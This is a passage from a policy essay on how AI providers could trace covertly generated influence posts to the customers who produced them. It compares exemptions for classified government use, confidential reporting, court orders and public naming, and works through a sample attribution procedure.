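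The provider would also be judging its own government, which can be a large customer and, as Anthropic found, a dangerous opponent. If Anthropic exempted American agencies and then published another report with no American operations in it, readers could not tell whether it had found none or had agreed not to look. Foreign governments would say, with some justification, that AI companies expose only America's rivals.

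Twitter and Meta set a better example in 2022 by applying their ordinary rules to accounts that served U.S. interests. This made their findings about Russia and Iran harder to dismiss. The U.S. government probably benefited too, because the embarrassment prompted a review of methods that weren't working.

Some secret influence work is easier to defend. Andrew Lohn, a former National Security Council official, told *The Intercept* that he would not be very concerned if foreign soldiers wrongly believed a raid was coming on Wednesday morning by helicopter instead of Tuesday night by boat. Armies have always deceived each other about such things. An exemption limited to deceiving enemy forces would not cover the vaccine campaign or the forty residents. But somebody has to check which kind of work the military is doing, and the provider can't do that on a classified network.

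### How an exemption could work

| Design | Who holds the records | Who could discover abuse | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exemption | The provider | The provider, and anyone it tells | Spies can target the records; agencies will buy elsewhere |
| Full exemption | Possibly nobody | Only people outside the system, such as journalists and social networks | The provider serves its own government and exposes others |
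| Government-held logs | The agency | Inspectors general and legislators | Depends on overseers who are independent and willing to act |

With no exemption, a provider would treat a military unit like any other customer, keep logs of its use and report covert campaigns. This is the fairest rule and the easiest to explain. But the Pentagon would not sign such a contract, and it could use another vendor or run an open-weight model on its own machines. The rule would therefore keep the provider out of secret persuasion without preventing much of it.

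Classified networks now operate under something close to a full exemption, since the provider sees nothing and an "any lawful use" clause removes its right to object. The government may keep its own records, but nobody outside it can reliably connect a published article to the model that generated it.

Under the third design, the agency would keep the prompts and outputs on its own classified system, and the provider would hold nothing. This resembles the customer-held logs that some businesses now use, and it has the same flaw, because the party under suspicion would hold the evidence. The agency could reduce the risk of tampering by giving a daily hash of its log to its inspector general, the official who investigates wrongdoing inside a department, so that any later change could be detected.

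Congress already requires much of the information that would make such a log useful. Each MISO notice has to describe the intended audience and the tactics. An inspector could take a random sample of outputs and compare them with the plan. If 2% of a campaign's messages were aimed at Americans, a sample of 200 would include at least one with a probability of

$$1-0.98^{200} \approx 98\%$$

The inspector would still have to recognise the message as part of an influence campaign, but this would be a much better check on compliance with the ban on influencing Americans than a briefing by the people running it. Claude Gov's risk scores suggest that some record-keeping is already technically feasible on these systems.

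The inspector could also search the log for a text that a social network or journalist had found suspicious, and investigate without revealing whether it matched. This secrecy would protect a legitimate operation, but it would also keep the council from learning who had invented the forty residents unless the government eventually declassified the operation. The council would still benefit if the overseers stopped the campaign.

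Much therefore depends on the overseers. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. Legislators are harder to remove, but they can't freely discuss secret briefings, and many may approve of a campaign that deceives only foreigners. Giving both groups access to the log would be safer than relying on either alone. A provider could make that access a condition of sale, but given Anthropic's experience, asking Congress to require it would be wiser.

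Government-held logs look like the best of these designs for classified networks, provided the exemption covers only those networks. A contractor who runs fake residents from an ordinary commercial account should get the same treatment as the content shop. The provider then doesn't have to decide whose propaganda is legitimate, and an agency that wants secrecy has a reason to keep its work on the classified network, where inspectors can see it.

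## Who should be able to ask for an attribution, and on what evidence?

For ordinary commercial accounts, the provider currently decides which texts to trace and who may learn the result, unless it receives a subpoena, court order or warrant. The table compares this arrangement with four alternatives.

| Regime | Who decides | Standard of proof | What the accused customer learns | How errors get corrected |
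|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capability | Nobody | None | Nothing | Provider records can't cause any, but people may still accuse each other on worse evidence |
| Voluntary tracing, as now | The provider | The provider's own, mostly unpublished | Usually that it has lost its account | Appeal to the same company |
| Mandatory capability, disclosure only by court order | A judge | Set by law, and higher for content than for a name | Often the request itself, before disclosure | Objection beforehand, then appeal |
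| Confidential reporting | The provider reports; an authority decides what to do | Suspicion | Usually nothing | Hardly at all, because the customer doesn't know |
| Public naming | Whoever publishes | None fixed, apart from libel law | Perhaps a request for comment | A published correction or a lawsuit |

If providers could trace nothing, both the technician who wrote to the council about the groundwater and the content shop would be safe. The council would have to protect itself. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) suggests that bodies relying on public comments take their own steps against generated ones. The council could, for example, check that each commenter lives in the region. That would stop forty invented residents from commenting without anyone learning who wrote what, but it wouldn't help on social networks,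 where councillors also read what people think.

### A provider with a stake in the argument

A provider that traces persuasion voluntarily acts as investigator and judge, and sometimes it is also an interested party. OpenAI was all three in June 2026, when it exposed Chinese accounts that had criticised American data centres. OpenAI needs many more data centres, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has admitted how unpopular they are (Osmonbekov, 2026, *‘Clearly, people hate data centers’*).

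The users had ChatGPT write short comments and draw comic strips blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. Accounts posing as Americans then posted them on X beside links to genuine news stories. OpenAI conceded that the posts had little effect. It said it published its findings to help governments, companies and the public recognise similar campaigns, and because the posts showed Chinese operators testing arguments against American AI infrastructure. Ben Nimmo, who led the investigation, told reporters that the debate already existed and that many people on both sides held their views sincerely. He objected to foreigners posing as Americans to shape the debate.

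OpenAI published screenshots of the posts and described the prompts, which were in simplified Chinese. It also summarised a work report, uploaded by the users, about building fake accounts that Facebook wouldn't detect. It did not publish the prompts or name the Chinese technology company it suspected. Readers could therefore confirm that the posts existed, but not that ChatGPT had written them or who had ordered them.

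The evidence was weaker for a related set of accounts, which falsely claimed that someone had stolen ChatGPT users' data. OpenAI was also the target of these claims. None of the posts appeared to come from its models, so it couldn't trace them through its logs. OpenAI linked the accounts to a second Chinese campaign, about tariffs, because they reposted that campaign's material and accounts from both groups quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours. X had independently suspended the accounts, which supports the claim that they were fake but doesn't show who ran them.

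Critics mostly accepted that the campaign had happened and questioned how people would use the finding. The Next Web's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to fuel opposition* (2026) calls the timing convenient, since presenting opposition as partly foreign helps OpenAI get data centres built. TechSpot points out that the complaint about electricity prices was true, citing a Bloomberg finding that they had risen by as much as 267% near data centres. Graphika, which had tracked the debate for a year, concluded that Americans were leading it, according to WIRED's *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers*. The Chinese embassy told Reuters it hadn't read the report but opposed "groundless attacks or smears" (PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT*).

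OpenAI had some support too. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told WIRED that the campaign fitted a pattern of Chinese state media and connected actors amplifying real American grievances, though he urged caution about its impact. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* notes that the company is not a neutral party but never blamed foreign propaganda for public opposition to data centres.

OpenAI traced the data-centre posts to a private company that probably worked for provincial governments, and did not attribute them to China's national leadership. But FDD's *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, described the same people as "operators working on behalf of Beijing". A provider can't control how others repeat its findings, but it can expect them to drop its qualifications when politicians already want a stronger claim.

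Nothing in the published evidence suggests that OpenAI invented or exaggerated the campaign. Its conflict of interest matters more for the cases it doesn't publish. In May, The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026) condemned a pro-AI group for promoting industry arguments through influencers who didn't disclose the sponsorship. The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign organisation, lists OpenAI among the group's funders. There is no sign that the influencers used ChatGPT. But if they had, OpenAI would have had to decide whether to expose a covert campaign that supported its own interests, and nobody outside the company would have known if it had chosen not to. An outside reviewer with access to the unpublished cases could check whether OpenAI treats its allies and critics alike.

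### Confidential reports

A legislature could instead make providers report suspected covert persuasion to an authority, as banks already must for suspicious transactions above $5,000. Banks may not tell the customer about a report, and the customer can't successfully sue them for making it. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), banks and other businesses filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports that year.

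It is hard to tell how useful these reports are. FinCEN, which collects them, says that 11.7% of the criminal investigations opened by the American tax authority began with a bank report of some kind. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, cites that figure as evidence that the system works badly, although it wrongly attributes all of it to suspicious activity reports. FinCEN instead emphasises that the main suspect appeared in at least one report in 88.6% of those cases. Neither figure measures how often a report changed the outcome. Government auditors found that law enforcement agencies mostly don't record this, as ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022) explains.

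FinCEN also lost track of who could see the reports and why. In 2019, it was giving complete copies of its data to 11 agencies, which had given access to about 35,000 users. Treasury OIG's *Audit of FinCEN's Management of BSA Data* (2026) found that FinCEN had not documented why it began sharing data in bulk and had never rechecked whether each agency still needed it. FinCEN accepted the auditors' recommendations and now plans to reassess access every five years.

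A similar database of suspected propagandists would be more dangerous, because it would record political views. If a provider mistook the technician for a paid campaigner, thousands of officials might be able to read the report, and she would never learn that it existed. Providers would also have reason to report too much, because a regulator could fine them for missing a campaign, while an unnecessary report would have almost no consequences for them.

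One part of the banking system is worth copying. Investigators can ask banks, through FinCEN, whether particular suspects hold accounts with them, but they must first have credible evidence of money laundering or terrorism. In fiscal 2025, investigators made 1,065 requests about 6,883 people and organisations and received 64,259 positive responses. A social network could likewise send suspicious posts to several AI providers at once, but only after showing why it thought the posts belonged to a covert campaign.

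The American duty to report child sexual abuse material works differently, because the material is illegal whoever made it. Online companies must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) when they become aware of it. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports that year. More than a tenth of those from industry lacked enough information to work out where the offence occurred. AI companies did particularly badly. Amazon's AI service sent more than 1.1 million reports about possible abuse images in training data, none with information about an offender or victim that police could use. More than half of the reports from xAI and Character Technologies did not establish a location either, although xAI and Amazon improved in early 2026.

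Poor reports waste their readers' time. Grossman, Pfefferkorn and Shah (2024), in *Challenges in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, interviewed 66 people from police forces, online platforms, NCMEC and civil society. Officers struggled to tell urgent cases from trivial ones, and sometimes investigated two reports before finding that both concerned the same person. If police have this much trouble with plainly illegal material, an election regulator would have more with millions of reports about text that looks like marketing.

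In the United States, a law that made providers search everyone's prompts for covert persuasion could also make a guilty operator harder to convict. Companies already have to report abuse material they find, but they don't have to look for it, and Grossman and colleagues explain that courts have so far treated their searches as voluntary. If officials directed the searches, a court might treat the company as an agent of the government and exclude evidence it had found without a warrant.

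### Asking a judge

Under the court-order regime, the law would require providers to keep enough evidence to trace a text, but they could reveal the customer only if a judge agreed. American courts already handle similar requests about anonymous internet users. In *Dendrite International v. Doe* (2001), a New Jersey appeals court set out a procedure for people who want to sue an anonymous critic:

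1. They try to notify the critic and allow time for a response.
2. They identify the exact statements they object to.
3. They produce enough evidence to support each part of their legal claim.
4. The judge weighs the strength of the case against the critic's right to speak anonymously.

The hydrologist whom a fake resident accused of falsifying samples could probably meet this test. The mining company probably couldn't get the technician identified unless it had evidence that her letter was false. Disliking a text or suspecting its author wouldn't be enough.

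In criminal cases, investigators seeking a warrant for content must show probable cause to believe that the content contains evidence of a crime. For some other records, they must give a judge specific facts showing that the records are relevant. They may be able to subpoena a name without a judge's approval. A rule for attribution shouldn't treat the customer's name as less sensitive than the content, because the name is what an anonymous author wants to keep secret.

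Courts are slow, and the provider may delete the log after 30 days. American officials can already require a communications provider to preserve existing records for 90 days while they seek an order, and can renew the requirement once. A council or a social network has no such power. Letting them request preservation would be a modest reform, since the provider could keep the matching records without showing them to anyone.

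The number of cases should be manageable. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI received only as many government requests as the number of suspicious activity reports banks file in about an hour and a half. The drawback of requiring providers to be able to attribute text is that every customer would lose the option of zero data retention (ZDR), or at least have to accept fingerprints or watermarks, so that a judge could occasionally identify one of them.

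### Naming in public

Anyone can name a suspected propagandist without a provider's help. In May 2026, the investor Kevin O'Leary claimed that two Utah organisations opposed to his planned data centre were Chinese "cells", and named people who worked for them. His evidence was that his staff had looked into internet addresses. NPR reports in *The theory taking the rich by storm*, on Morning Edition, that both organisations denied the claim and that some of the people he named had already left their jobs. O'Leary had linked one of the organisations, Alliance for a Better Utah, to millions of dollars of Chinese money, but NPR checked its tax filings and found that its 2024 revenue was about $200,000, in line with previous years.

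Like the mining company, O'Leary wanted to build something and accused local opponents of working for someone else. The accused had to prove that they weren't, and no official procedure existed to clear them. A provider's logs wouldn't have cleared them either, because the lack of a match doesn't prove that nobody paid.

Better evidence makes naming fairer but doesn't remove the danger to bystanders. When OpenAI named the International Burke Institute in August, outsiders could check much of what the company wrote about the institute's website. For *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) spoke to a professor whom the institute listed as an expert, and she said she had no connection with it. Jessica Brandt of the Council on Foreign Relations found that the institute also listed at least three of the council's current or former experts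 who had never heard of it.

These checks supported the claim that the institute had borrowed other people's reputations, but they did not establish who controlled the institute. The Jerusalem Post reported that the institute publicly rejected the accusation and argued that it wasn't responsible for everyone who shared its work. The people who represented it in Israel now have to live with the accusation, whether or not they knew about the Russian users.

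A later correction may not reach everyone who read the original claim, so a provider that wants to name someone should first ask them for a response and publish it with the accusation. The provider should also state separately how confident it is about the account, the organisation and the client.

### What researchers have proposed

Goldstein and colleagues also proposed that social networks and AI providers cooperate to identify generated content. A network can see that one operator controls forty accounts, and a provider can check whether its model wrote their posts. Companies now do some of this informally, as when OpenAI tipped off Anthropic about the Kenyan operator. Nobody has published common rules for these exchanges, including what evidence a company must show before it asks for an attribution.

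Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Generative AI models should include detection mechanisms as a condition for public release* that a developer should have to demonstrate a reliable way of detecting its model's output before releasing the model to the public. Anyone could then submit a text or picture and ask whether the model had produced it. California now requires much of this for pictures, video and audio, but not for text.

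A public detector is reasonably safe for privacy because it identifies a model and not a customer, but that would limit its usefulness to the council. The content shop could also test reworded comments on it until one went undetected.

Two proposals from 2026, Chocron and colleagues' method for tracing AI agents and Gottheimer's bill on foreign cloud customers, reach further down the chain. Neither provides a way for the council to request an attribution or for an accused customer to respond.

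### One request, from forty posts to a decision

A workable procedure could borrow from several of these models. The provider would run the search, a reviewer independent of the provider would decide whether to release a finding, and only a judge could order the release of a customer's name. Suppose a social network asks for help with forty posts supporting the mine, each from a different fake resident.

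In its request, the network explains that all forty accounts opened within two days and connect from the same internet address. It sends the posts and their exact times. It also mixes in forty posts about the mine from long-standing accounts that it believes are genuine, without telling the provider's staff which are which, much as police place a suspect among volunteers in an identity parade.

The reviewer looks for evidence of concealment that doesn't depend on the posts' opinions. The shared address and opening dates are enough to justify a search. If the mining company had submitted the technician's letter, the reviewer would reject the request at this stage, because a single unsigned letter is not evidence of a covert campaign.

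The provider searches its records for the posts, preserves any matching records and counts the matches. For very short posts, a search might find a quarter of the true matches and wrongly match 1% of unrelated posts. If the reviewer requires at least five matches out of forty, a real campaign would pass about 98% of the time. Forty unrelated posts would pass about once in 20,000 requests, if the errors are independent. In this case, eleven of the suspicious posts match and one of the genuine posts does.

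Nine of the eleven matches came from the application maker's account. The other two came from unrelated customers, whom the provider disregards. A large account will have some matches by chance, so the application maker checks its own records for the nine requests and finds that all of them came from one subscriber, the content shop.

**Innocent explanations.** The prompts asked the model to write the comments, and each output came before the matching post, so the shop wasn't a fact-checker pasting in someone else's text. The requests fit the shop's usual hours and connections, which makes a stolen login unlikely.

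The reviewer sends the shop the nine posts and gives it ten days to respond while the provider keeps the records. The shop replies that it wrote ordinary marketing copy and doesn't know who posted it. That could be true, so the reviewer compares the address behind the fake accounts with the one the shop uses to log in and finds that they match.

The reviewer tells the network that one customer generated at least nine of the forty posts and appears to control the accounts. The network can remove them, the application maker can close the shop's account, and the council can learn that it should stop treating the forty residents as separate people. None of this requires publishing the shop's name. The hydrologist can ask a judge for the name if she wants to sue.

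With weaker evidence, the procedure should stop earlier:

| What the provider or reviewer finds | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Two matches out of forty, or as many matches among the genuine posts | Report "no attribution", delete the search results and leave every account alone |
| Many matches, scattered among unrelated customers | The same, since the residents may have copied a leaflet |
| The prompts already contained the comments | Stop, and don't reveal whose account it was |
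| A thief probably used the account | Warn the account holder and stop tracing the holder |
| The shop generated the comments, but its login address doesn't match | Report that one customer generated them, without accusing it of posting them |

Even the successful trace does not reach the mining company. The reviewer may suspect the company because it would benefit, but has no record of a contract, payment or message connecting it to the shop. The reviewer should therefore report that the client is unknown. The council can ask the company whether it paid for online support, and a court or regulator with the necessary powers could demand the shop's invoices.

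The reviewer should also keep a record of every request, including those it refuses, and publish the totals each year. This would make it easier to spot a network that repeatedly asks about critics of its business. If the shop later proves that the finding was wrong, the reviewer can use the record to notify everyone who received the finding.
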